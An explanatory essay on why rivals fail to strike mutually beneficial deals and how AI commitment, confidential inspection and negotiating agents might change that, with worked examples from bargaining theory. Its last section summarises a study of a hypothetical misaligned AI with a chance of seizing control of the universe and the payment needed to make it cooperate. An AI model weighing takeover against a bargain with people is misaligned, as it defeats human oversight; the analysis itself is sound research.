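# How Advanced AI Could Make New Agreements Possible Between Rivals

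## Why do rivals fail to make deals that would benefit them both?

Bargaining theory is the study, within economics and political science, of how parties with conflicting interests reach agreements and why they sometimes fail to. Its central puzzle is why states go to war, firms go to court and unions go on strike when a settlement would have saved the money or lives lost in the fight. Researchers in a field called cooperative AI now ask whether advanced AI could make some of these settlements possible, for instance by binding its owners to a promise or by checking a rival's secrets without leaking them. The answer depends a good deal on why rivals fail to settle.

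Finland and the Soviet Union tried and failed to reach a deal in the autumn of 1939. Their frontier was 32 kilometres from Leningrad, close enough for long-range guns to hit the city, and on 14 October Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, handed the Finnish envoy J. K. Paasikivi a proposal to move it. Under the Soviet government's *Memorandum of the Government of the U.S.S.R.* (1939), Finland would give up several islands, part of the Karelian Isthmus and some land in the far north, 2,761 square kilometres in all, in exchange for about 5,500 square kilometres of Soviet territory. It would also lease the port of Hanko to the Soviet Union for 30 years as a naval base, with a garrison of up to 5,000 men. Finland would have received about twice as much land as it gave up, but the two areas were very different. The American minister in Helsinki, Schoenfeld, reported in *The Minister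 in Finland (Schoenfeld) to the Secretary of State* that some 60,000 Finns lived in the isthmus territory. The Finns offered islands but refused the base. On 23 October the Soviet government (1939) answered that Hanko was "an absolutely essential minimum condition".

Soviet troops attacked on 30 November. The Winter War lasted 105 days and left some 26,000 Finns and at least 125,000 Soviet soldiers dead or missing. Finland lost a tenth of its area (Lähteenmäki, 2014, *Bad blood and humiliation*). At the peace talks, Paasikivi reminded the Soviet side that Stalin had asked for far less before the war. Paasikivi later thought that a few small concessions and careful diplomacy could have prevented the war, and so did Mannerheim, the Finnish commander-in-chief. Stalin called the war inevitable. Many historians believe he wanted the whole country from the start, in which case the October terms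 were never a real offer. The Finnish government had no way to be sure whether they were, which was a large part of why the two sides failed to agree.

### The bargaining range

A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. For Finland and the Soviet Union, it turned out to be war. The *surplus* is the total value of an agreement minus the combined value of the parties' outside options, and the *bargaining range* is the set of terms that every party prefers to its outside option. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Replacing a war with any deal inside the bargaining range is a Pareto improvement, but replacing one such deal with another usually isn't, because one side gains what the other loses.

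In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is costly, there is always a bargaining range, a set of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The surplus from a deal is $40, which is the combined cost of the fight they avoid.

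The argument also holds for unequal rivals. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side's fighting cost is 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5 and B will concede any share below 0.7, so both prefer a settlement that gives A a share strictly between 0.5 and 0.7. If *p* is A's chance of winning and *c* is each side's cost, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, whatever the value of *p*. If A's chance rises to 0.9, the range moves to between 0.8 and 1.0. B then gets less than 0.2 of the prize, but both sides still do better by settling.

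This result undercuts some familiar explanations of war, such as that no world government exists to stop an attack, or that a leader expects to gain more from a war than he loses by fighting it. Both can be true even when there is a deal that both sides would prefer to war, so neither explains why the two sides didn't take it. Fearon's result assumes that the war has one true probability of victory, that leaders do not prefer a gamble to its average value, and that the parties can divide the stake finely. He thought none of these assumptions was especially restrictive. He then found three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on a deal within the bargaining range, though he thought the third was much the weakest.

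### Secrets and bluffs

*Private information* is information relevant to the bargain that one party has and another does not. Suppose A still puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, while B, which knows more about its own army, puts B's chance at 0.7. A will not settle for less than 0.5, and B will not settle for less than 0.6. These demands add up to 1.1, but the whole prize is 1, so no split satisfies both.

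Ignorance alone does not explain the war, because the two sides could share what they know, correct their estimates and find the range again. Fearon argues that each side also wants a good share within the range, which gives it a reason to lie. Suppose again that both agree A would win with probability 0.6. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A does not know B's cost of fighting, which is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and 0.1 otherwise. If A demands 0.7, B accepts whatever its cost. If A demands 0.9, a high-cost B is just willing to accept and a low-cost B fights. A's average payoff is then 0.78 (0.7 × 0.9 plus 0.3 × 0.5, where 0.5 is A's payoff from war). This is more than 0.7, so A makes the larger demand and runs a 30 per cent risk of war. B could announce that its cost is low, but A would learn nothing from this, because a high-cost B would say the same to get a smaller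 demand.

In July 1914, Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government can make its word more believable by doing something expensive that a bluffer would be less willing to do, such as mobilising troops. But the most convincing signals also tend to make war more likely.

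Sometimes a government wants its rival to know the truth but cannot reveal it without weakening its own position. Before their 1904 war with Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan might have won concessions by revealing its strength to Russia. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

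In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) argued that his colleagues relied too heavily on secrets to explain war. After a few years of fighting, both sides in a civil war usually have a fair idea of each other's strength, yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Secrets also don't easily explain why Britain went to war in 1939, since the more its leaders learned about Hitler's aims, the surer they became that they could not accommodate him. If Powell is right, a technology that only revealed the truth would leave many of the worst conflicts unresolved.

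### Promises that the other side cannot trust

A *commitment problem* is a failure to agree because a party would later gain by breaking its promise, and the others know it. The simplest model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Their payoffs are as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
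| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is the game's only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Each player gets 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. With mutual defection as the outside option, the surplus from cooperating is 4 (a total of 6 minus a total of 2). The players can't collect this surplus by talking beforehand, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs. They need a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have good reason to believe its maker will keep.

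Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep agreements without an outside enforcer, because each can punish the other later for defecting now. Fearon gives an example where this fails. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce, and the threat of later punishment doesn't help because the victim would be dead.

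States come close to this position when attacking first brings a large advantage. In the example with the prize worth 1, suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will attack unless peace gives it at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.55, so no division keeps both from attacking. Many divisions would still be better for both than the war that follows, but each gives at least one side a reason to break it. Fearon doubted that the pure form of this problem had caused many wars. Even in 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in striking first, he found none who reasoned that the advantage made every settlement worthless. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would keep, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

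Another version of the problem arises when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of strength. Fearon again uses Finland as an example. The islands Stalin wanted were tiny, but the Finns believed that once he held them he would use his improved position to press for more, and no promise he made in October 1939 could have stopped him from doing so later. Both sides may have preferred the swap to the war, if the Soviet Union could have committed itself not to demand more. Fearon suggests this as a possibility, and adds that private information also hampered the talks. A state whose power is growing has a related problem, because it cannot guarantee that it will still keep a deal once it is stronger.

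### Prizes that do not divide

Fearon's third reason is that some stakes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be split between two candidates. If neither side will accept the other's candidate, the bargaining range looks empty.

Fearon himself did not find this explanation very convincing. The loser can be compensated with something else. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting over them. When governments refuse such arrangements, the cause is usually domestic politics, as in 1870, when nobody would have accepted kings who alternated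 every three years.

Powell went further, pointing out that a war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and a destructive one. In the running example, war gives A the prize with probability 0.6 and destroys 0.1 on each side, so A expects 0.5 and B expects 0.3. If the rivals drew lots at the same odds instead, A would expect 0.6 and B 0.4, so both would gain even though the prize can't be divided. But the loser of the draw would then have every reason to go back on the bargain and fight. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't then go to court anyway. He concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, which leaves two rational explanations of war. His argument seems logically sound. It also implies that anything that could hold a loser to the result of a lottery would make it possible to settle disputes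 that now look hopeless.

### The cost of making the deal

Making a deal has its own costs, because somebody has to find the other party, work out what each side wants, write down the terms and check that people follow them. Economists call these *transaction costs*. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could trade with one another. His answer, according to a chapter on Coase from Essential Scholars (2023), was that firms keep down "the cost of using the price system". In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he applied the same idea to legal rights. If bargaining cost nothing, a right would end up with whoever could make the most of it, because that party would buy the right if a court had given it to the other. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Coase in 1991 concludes that without transaction costs a great deal of legislation would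 be pointless.

Transaction costs can prevent a deal even when the parties trust each other. Suppose that smoke from a factory does $20 of harm to each of 100 households, and that a filter would stop it for $1,000. The households would gain $2,000 from the filter, leaving a surplus of $1,000 after paying for it. But if meeting, haggling and collecting the money takes $15 worth of each household's time, arranging the deal costs $1,500, which is more than the surplus, so the smoke continues. This obstacle is probably minor between two governments on the edge of war, since diplomats cost far less than armies. It matters most when there are many parties and each has little at stake.

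### Leaders who gain from war or misjudge it

Critics of Fearon's model object that it treats each state as a single sensible person. Rulers order wars, but soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the cost. Suppose A's ruler bears none of A's fighting cost and gets 0.15 in plunder or prestige from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.75 to the ruler, but B would rather fight than concede more than 0.7. No deal is acceptable to both, although A's people would still be better off with one. Fearon deliberately left out such cases, though he said he believed they were very important in practice.

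Fearon also left out misjudgement, even though his own evidence counts against part of his theory. If secrets about military strength were a common cause of war, leaders in a crisis should take an opponent's firmness as a sign that the opponent is stronger than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear instance of this. He accepted that bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work through complicated problems, may explain more of these disagreements than secrets do. The Winter War fits that view fairly well. Stalin had promised to march into Finland within a couple of weeks, and according to Lähteenmäki, his exiled rival Trotsky thought that Stalin had by then destroyed many of the advisers who might have known better. Better advice could help a leader who misjudges a war, but it would do much less to restrain one who profits from it.

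### What AI might change

People hope AI will improve *implementation ability*, the capacity to carry out terms in practice, including finding, checking and enforcing them and producing the promised goods. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) connect two such abilities directly to Fearon's causes. The first is *conditional commitment*, a binding rule that makes one party's action depend on what another has committed to, which addresses the commitment problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself removes the other player's reason to defect. The second is *conditional disclosure*, which addresses private information. In their example, a country could avert a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but it refuses because they would also discover its weak point, and war follows.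 A device that disclosed the facts only to a rival already bound not to exploit them would remove that fear. Confidential inspection, in which a machine examines a site or a computer and reports only whether its owner is complying, would help with both private information and the commitment problem. Automated enforcement would address the commitment problem and could also hold the loser of a lottery to the result. AI agents that search for partners and draft terms would reduce Coase's transaction costs. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their two abilities as an upper bound on what very capable agents could achieve together, and wrote in 2023 that the systems of the time did not have them.

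## When does a new ability make a new deal possible?

A deal often faces more than one obstacle, so a technology that removes only one may change nothing. In the smoking factory example, arranging for a filter took $1,500 worth of the households' time, more than the $1,000 surplus. Suppose AI agents could arrange it for $15. The households still won't pay if they expect the factory to install the filter and then switch it off at night to save electricity. They also need a way to check the filter, and a penalty large enough to make the factory keep it running.

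A deal has to meet three conditions. Some set of terms must leave every party better off than its outside option, reaching those terms must cost less than the surplus, and each party must have a reason to comply after signing. When the parties can pay one another, terms that meet the first condition exist whenever the surplus is positive. Without payments, such terms may not exist, because the factory doesn't benefit from the households' gain unless they can pay it a share.

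A new ability makes a deal possible only if it fixes every condition that fails. In the smoke example, the conditions on cost and compliance both fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer cooperation to mutual defection and can negotiate at no cost, so a binding promise would be enough. If a ruler profits from war and no terms suit both sides, neither free negotiation nor perfect inspection will help. Only something that makes war less attractive to the ruler, or peace more attractive, can make a deal possible. Even when all three conditions hold, the parties can lose the deal by bluffing for a larger share.

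Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* divides the problem differently, into four kinds of transaction cost: learning the facts, working out what one wants, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing the result. It helps to split the last kind in two, because the price of an inspection is part of the cost of the deal, while whether the inspection deters cheating is a matter of compliance. An inspection may be inexpensive but deter nobody, or be effective but cost more than the deal is worth.

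### How much inspection is enough?

Suppose two states agree to stop work on a weapon. Let *t* be what a state gains if it carries on in secret and nobody finds out, and let *L* be what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, cheating brings an average of (1 − *q*)*t* − *qL*. The state has no reason to cheat as long as this is zero or less, which means that

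*q* ≥ *t* / (*t* + *L*).

With *t* = 40 and *L* = 60, *q* must be at least 0.4. At exactly 0.4, a state that cheats has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 40 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 60. The expected gain and expected loss are both 24, so on average the state gains nothing by cheating.

If AI makes the forbidden weapon much more useful and raises *t* to 140, the required probability of detection rises to 0.7. Inspectors who catch half of all cheating used to be good enough, because a state that cheated lost 10 on average. It would now gain 40 on average, so the agreement fails even though the inspectors are as good as before and neither government has become less honest. The two states could save the agreement by raising the chance of detection to 0.7 or, if that stays at 0.5, by raising the penalty from 60 to 140. AI might well help the inspectors too, but detection would have to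 improve enough to offset the larger gain from cheating. Even a major technical improvement, from 0.5 to 0.65, would leave cheating profitable.

If the penalty stays at 60 while the temptation grows to 540, inspectors have to catch nine cheats in ten. If there is no penalty, detection has to be certain, and even then the cheat only breaks even. Fearon's two gunslingers are in roughly this position, because a dead victim can't punish the shooter. For the same reason, a secret weapon counts as undetected in this formula if inspectors discover it only after it has given its owner a decisive advantage.

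False alarms make the requirement stricter. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10 per cent of the time, and each accusation brings the full penalty of 60, the state loses 6 on average. In the original example, inspectors would then need a 0.46 chance of catching a real cheat, up from 0.4. The honest state must also expect to gain more than 6 from the agreement, or it won't sign. An AI monitor that flags everything suspicious could therefore weaken the agreement.

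The formula has to hold for each party separately, and the two may face very different temptations to cheat. It also depends on what each party believes about *q*. A government that overrates its ability to hide things will cheat under inspections that would otherwise deter it. Governments may also refuse the inspections that would work best, because these would expose their secrets.

### Better alternatives can close a deal

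AI can also prevent a deal while making it more valuable. Suppose A and B could produce 100 together, and each could get 40 alone. The surplus is 20, and any split that gives each more than 40 makes both better off. AI then raises the value of the joint project to 110, but it also increases what A can get alone. If A can now get 70 or more alone, no split makes both better off.

| | Joint value | A's outside option | B's outside option | Surplus |
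|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| AI helps A somewhat | 110 | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| AI helps A a great deal | 110 | 75 | 40 | −5 |

In the last row, A won't accept less than 75 and B won't accept less than 40, so a deal would have to be worth at least 115. The joint project is worth 10 more than before, but A's alternative has improved by 35, so a deal is no longer possible. That isn't necessarily a waste, because if A really can produce 75 alone, the two are better off apart than together. But this may not hold if some of A's 75 comes at the expense of outsiders, whose losses aren't counted here.

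B can end up worse off even when the deal survives. If the two always split the surplus equally, each got 50 before. In the middle row, A gets 62.5 and B gets 47.5, so B loses 2.5 even though the total has grown from 100 to 110. The new deal is a Pareto improvement over no deal, but not over the old deal.

In a war, whatever improves one side's odds usually worsens the other's, so a change in the odds moves Fearon's bargaining range without shrinking it. Lowering the cost of fighting does shrink it. In the example where A wins with probability 0.6, the range for A's share ran from 0.5 to 0.7. If autonomous weapons cut each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.02, it runs from 0.58 to 0.62. Both sides would still rather settle, but where they could once disagree about A's chance of winning by almost 0.2 and still find terms, a disagreement of more than 0.04 now leaves no terms that both will accept.

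AI agents may let their owners bargain as if they had a strong outside option. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) recall an old result in bargaining theory, that it can help to send a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are. Human negotiators have their own preferences, but an owner could in principle give an AI agent almost any preferences. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 and each needs at least 40. If both build agents that refuse anything under 55, the agents can't agree, although their owners could have. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus a deal would have created.

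### When talk becomes cheap

The case for AI is clearest in deals with many parties. Suppose twenty firms on a river could gain a total of $50,000 by coordinating when they discharge waste water. Each firm affects all the others, so every pair has to talk, and twenty firms form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2). At $500 a pair, the talks would cost $95,000, which is more than the deal is worth, so the firms would forgo it. If AI cut the cost to $5 a pair, the talks would cost $950 and leave $49,050 to share. The deal becomes worthwhile once talks cost less than about $263 a pair.

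This example slightly overstates the benefit of AI. If the firms hired a coordinator to speak to each of them once, the twenty conversations would cost $10,000 even at the old price. And in a large enough group, talks between every pair can cost more than the deal is worth, even at $5 each. If 2,000 such firms could gain $5 million in total, their 1,999,000 pairs would spend nearly $10 million. Good organisation can sometimes replace cheap communication, but very large groups need both.

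Economists use the term *Coasean bargaining* for private deals of this kind between the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could make such deals far more common by reducing the costs of search, communication and contracting. An agent needs only computing power to collect dozens of quotes at once, keep many negotiations open and wait for months. The paper gives the example of an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027, which would take a person more hours than the saving is worth.

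They also think agents could make better matching methods practical. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant first applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. But the method requires full rankings, and nobody wants to rank a thousand jobs. An agent could work out a ranking from a few paragraphs about what a person likes.

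Rothschild, commenting on the paper in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, adds that some of the gains may come from trades worth less than a cent, too little to justify a person's attention. But cheaper technology may not make bargaining cheaper, because, as Rothschild also points out, the big online platforms could block outside agents, keep the cost of communication artificially high and go on collecting much of the surplus.

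Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay written in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent for a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel trucks into the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and either pays or goes round. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the road. Krier sees this as better than a ban, which treats essential and frivolous trips alike. He suggests that work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies.

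Krier's scheme could also help large, poorly organised groups. The AI agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a joint price for accepting a factory's emissions. At present, each resident has too little at stake to organise the others, so the factory may face no opposition. This is probably the strongest part of his case, because the main obstacle is the effort of organising, which AI should be able to reduce.

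### Congestion and signatures

AI agents can make some deals harder to reach when everyone uses one. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated market in which customers look for contractors. When every customer had an AI agent, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, and the net benefit of the market fell by 88 per cent. Adding prices recovered most of the loss, because customers had to show how much they wanted the job done and no longer all needed to message every contractor. These figures come from one artificial market, but Shahidi and colleagues note that employers already have the same trouble with AI-written job applications.

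A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's website observed that some transaction costs are useful because the effort of overcoming them shows what a person really wants. A carefully written application, for example, used to suggest that the applicant cared about the job. If an AI agent can write a thousand of them overnight, the employer needs another way to tell who is serious.

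Other costs remain because people have to approve the result. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, asks who will sign a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any human could understand, and whether the signer should be liable for it. Legal review alone could easily undo the savings on the river. If each of the twenty firms spends $3,000 on lawyers to check the final agreement, they spend $60,000 in total and lose the deal again, however little their agents charged for the talks. Bryan expects the benefits of AI agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years. He compares the agents to the tractor, which needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos and mechanics before it transformed farming.

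### Secrets survive cheap talk

Even if negotiating took no time, effort or money, people would still have private information. Krier's proposal for dealing with residents who hold out for an absurd price illustrates the problem. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating can prevent the deal but can't increase anyone's payment.

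That is true of most of the homeowners, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the project is worth $100,000 to the developer. If all three must agree and receive the same price, the price has to be $30,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If the third owner claims to need $33,000, the total rises to $99,000, the developer still accepts, and the third owner gains $3,000 by exaggerating. The software could prevent this by fixing the price in advance at, say, $25,000. But then the third owner refuses and the project fails, although the developer could have paid all three what they needed and kept $40,000. Krier also suggests an annual tax on the value each owner claims. That would discourage exaggeration, but people who honestly value their homes highly would also have to pay more.

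Better software can't fully solve the problem of private information. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, and neither knows for certain that a trade would benefit both, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless the rules force someone to take part or bring in outside money. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Under the best rules that do neither, the two trade only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does, and they lose about 16 per cent of the potential gains. This result holds even if communication takes no time or effort.

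Experiments with people support this. In McKelvey and Page's *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (2000), pairs of people bargained with or without full information about each other. Private information led to significantly more inefficient results, and many negotiations broke down. Forethought, a research group enthusiastic about AI mediators, accepts the theoretical point. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a neutral system that would hear both sides' secrets and search for a deal without leaking them. Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the system, but hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile or hard to do well, which seems a reasonable aim.

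An agent may also struggle to get accurate information from its own side. Bryan imagines a car maker's agent negotiating for a new part. The agent has to ask the workers how much the part would help, and a worker who fears a higher production target has reason to understate the benefit. As a result, the agent can buy the wrong thing even if it bargains perfectly with the supplier.

### Who owns the right, and who can pay

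People can bargain over a right only if somebody has it. Coase discussed an English case in which a doctor built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen, and the noise of the confectioner's machinery then kept him from listening to patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Suppose the machinery was worth £300 to the confectioner and did £200 of harm to the doctor. If bargaining were free, the confectioner would pay the doctor between £200 and £300 and keep the machinery running. The machinery would also have kept running if the court had ruled the other way, because the doctor wouldn't have paid the £300 it would have taken to stop it.

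If bargaining costs £150, more than the £100 surplus, the ruling decides whether the machinery runs. If the doctor wins, the machinery stops and the £100 is lost. Coase concluded that once bargaining is costly, the initial assignment of rights affects how efficiently the economy works. An AI agent that cut the cost to £1 would make the bargain worthwhile again, but the ruling would still decide whether the doctor received more than £200 or nothing.

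Krier accepts this and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it. He also relies on the state to enforce the resulting deals, since a court must be able to make the trucking company pay its clean air fee. Rival states that dispute a territory lack this starting point, because no court can reliably assign the territory to one of them. Each therefore bargains from what it thinks it could take or hold by force.

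The same weakness appears inside a country when one party to the deal is the government. Rulers can't easily commit to not abusing their power later, so Krier proposes public records and automated auditing. In the compliance formula, these raise *q*, the chance of catching the ruler. But if nobody can punish the ruler, *L* stays close to zero and even near-certain detection won't be enough. Auditing will work best where courts, voters or rivals can already punish a ruler for breaking a promise.

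Fairness is a separate problem, because what people will pay depends on what they have. Krier describes a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash now. Both sides may prefer the sale to no sale, but the price still reflects the farmer's poverty. For some community decisions, Krier would replace payments with equal votes. He would also have governments provide basic agents to people who can't afford them, much as they provide public defenders. He expects good agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

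The comparison with phones may not hold. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's performance might depend on how much computing power its owner buys, in which case people could spend more when more is at stake. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which some AI agents obtained much better deals than others. A voucher for a basic agent guarantees a tenant some representation, but the landlord may still have a much better negotiator.

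Ammann acknowledges that the rich typically get richer from trade, but suggests this might be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice starts with two units of resources, Bob starts with one, and both double every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. That is a fair point about food, medicine or anything else that growth can supply, but it is less reassuring about things in fixed supply, such as a particular piece of land. Alice can outbid Bob for those every year, and after ten years her lead has grown from one unit to 1,024.

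## Does a much larger prize make rivals readier to share?

Ammann hoped that fast growth would make inequality easier to bear. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, goes further. He argues that if rivals can see that AI is about to multiply what the world produces, they will have much less reason to fight over their shares of it. He argued this in a 2018 talk in London and again in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopia" is his name for outcomes in which every party gains a great deal.

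### How growth changes the gamble

Suppose A and B each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. If the total grows by half and A takes 90 per cent of it, B ends up with 0.15, down from 0.5. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes 90 per cent, B gets 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

Drexler uses *logarithmic utility* to measure how much the parties care about these amounts. Every doubling of wealth is then worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

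Now let A choose between an equal split of the enlarged total and an attempt to take 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, the growth never comes and A still has 0.5. Let *G* be the number by which the total is multiplied. In natural logarithms, a successful grab is worth ln(0.9*G*) − ln(0.5*G*) more than an equal split. *G* cancels out, leaving ln 1.8, or about 0.59, however large the total becomes. What changes is how much A can lose. A failed grab costs A the whole gain from sharing, which is ln(0.5*G*) − ln 0.5 = ln *G*. If *p* is the probability of failure, the grab pays only when (1 − *p*) × 0.59 is more than *p* × ln *G*, or

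*p* < 0.59 / (0.59 + ln *G*).

When the total grows by half, ln *G* is 0.41, and A does better by grabbing unless the probability of failure is above about 0.59. This figure matches the utility gap only by coincidence. When the total grows a thousandfold, ln *G* is 6.9, and a failure probability of about 0.08 is enough to deter A, so A would have to be about 92 per cent sure of winning to attempt the grab. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would turn out.

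A real fight could also leave A worse off than before. If a failed grab leaves A with only a tenth of its original holding, the break-even probability drops to 0.18 when the total grows by half and 0.06 when it grows a thousandfold. The danger of ruin is therefore a strong deterrent even without very large growth.

Drexler notes in a footnote that the logarithmic model doesn't describe people very well. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would usually care much more about doubling that income than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year, but the model treats the two differences as equal. For personal consumption this helps his case, since it suggests people would care even less about the larger share than the model implies.

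### Would the other side resist?

Drexler said in his talk that "greed brings risk," meaning that a party that tries to take nearly everything will provoke the others. But the same arithmetic applies to B and weakens its reason to resist. When the total grows by half, giving in leaves B with 0.15, so B would rather see the deal collapse and keep its 0.5. When the total grows a thousandfold, giving in leaves B with 100. Suppose resisting either restores the equal split, which gives B 500, or wrecks the growth and leaves B with 0.5. B should then resist only if its chance of success is at least 77 per cent.

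A might therefore meet the least resistance when the prize is largest. B could still fight out of anger, or because giving in would invite more demands. Without those motives, abundance may do more to prevent war than to make the shares fair.

### Rivals who never have enough

Much of the effect disappears if a party values resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good. If the total grows a thousandfold, such a party gets 500 from sharing and 900 from a successful grab. Compared with sharing, a grab gains it 400 if it succeeds and loses it 499.5 if it fails, so only a failure probability above 0.44 will deter it. When the total grows by half, the threshold is 0.71. Growth beyond a thousandfold makes almost no difference, because the possible gain and loss grow together.

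People may also become more like this as they get richer. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that people's desire for personal comforts fades quickly as they get more of them, while their desire to promote a cause may fade slowly or not at all. Very rich people who care even slightly about such a cause would then spend most of their wealth on it. Suppose A's utility is logarithmic until A has ten times its present holding, and A then puts every further unit into a cause it values linearly. The table shows how likely failure must be to deter each kind of party.

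| Total multiplied by | Logarithmic | Linear | Logarithmic at first, then linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A tenfold increase in the prize makes the party with a cause much more cautious, but a thousandfold increase makes it bolder again. By then its personal wants are a small part of what is at stake, and it can always use more galaxies to further its cause.

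The cause can be selfish. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the examples of someone who wants ever more shrines to their own image or thousands of blissful copies of themselves. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. That is weak evidence of how people a million times richer would behave, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

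How much people must offer an AI to cooperate depends heavily on whether its utility from resources is linear or diminishing. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI whose goals its makers did not intend, and which has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of the universe. If it values resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe for cooperation to be the better choice. If its utility from *w* dollars is instead 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>, which rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1, it would cooperate for about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that people would pay.

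That result depends on utility having a ceiling, and logarithmic utility has none. If an AI with logarithmic utility had an even chance of winning a prize and would be left with $1 if it failed, it would turn down a certain $1 million for a chance at any prize above $1 trillion. A fixed payment becomes less attractive to such a rival as the prize grows, so a larger prize makes it readier to share only if the offer to that rival grows too.

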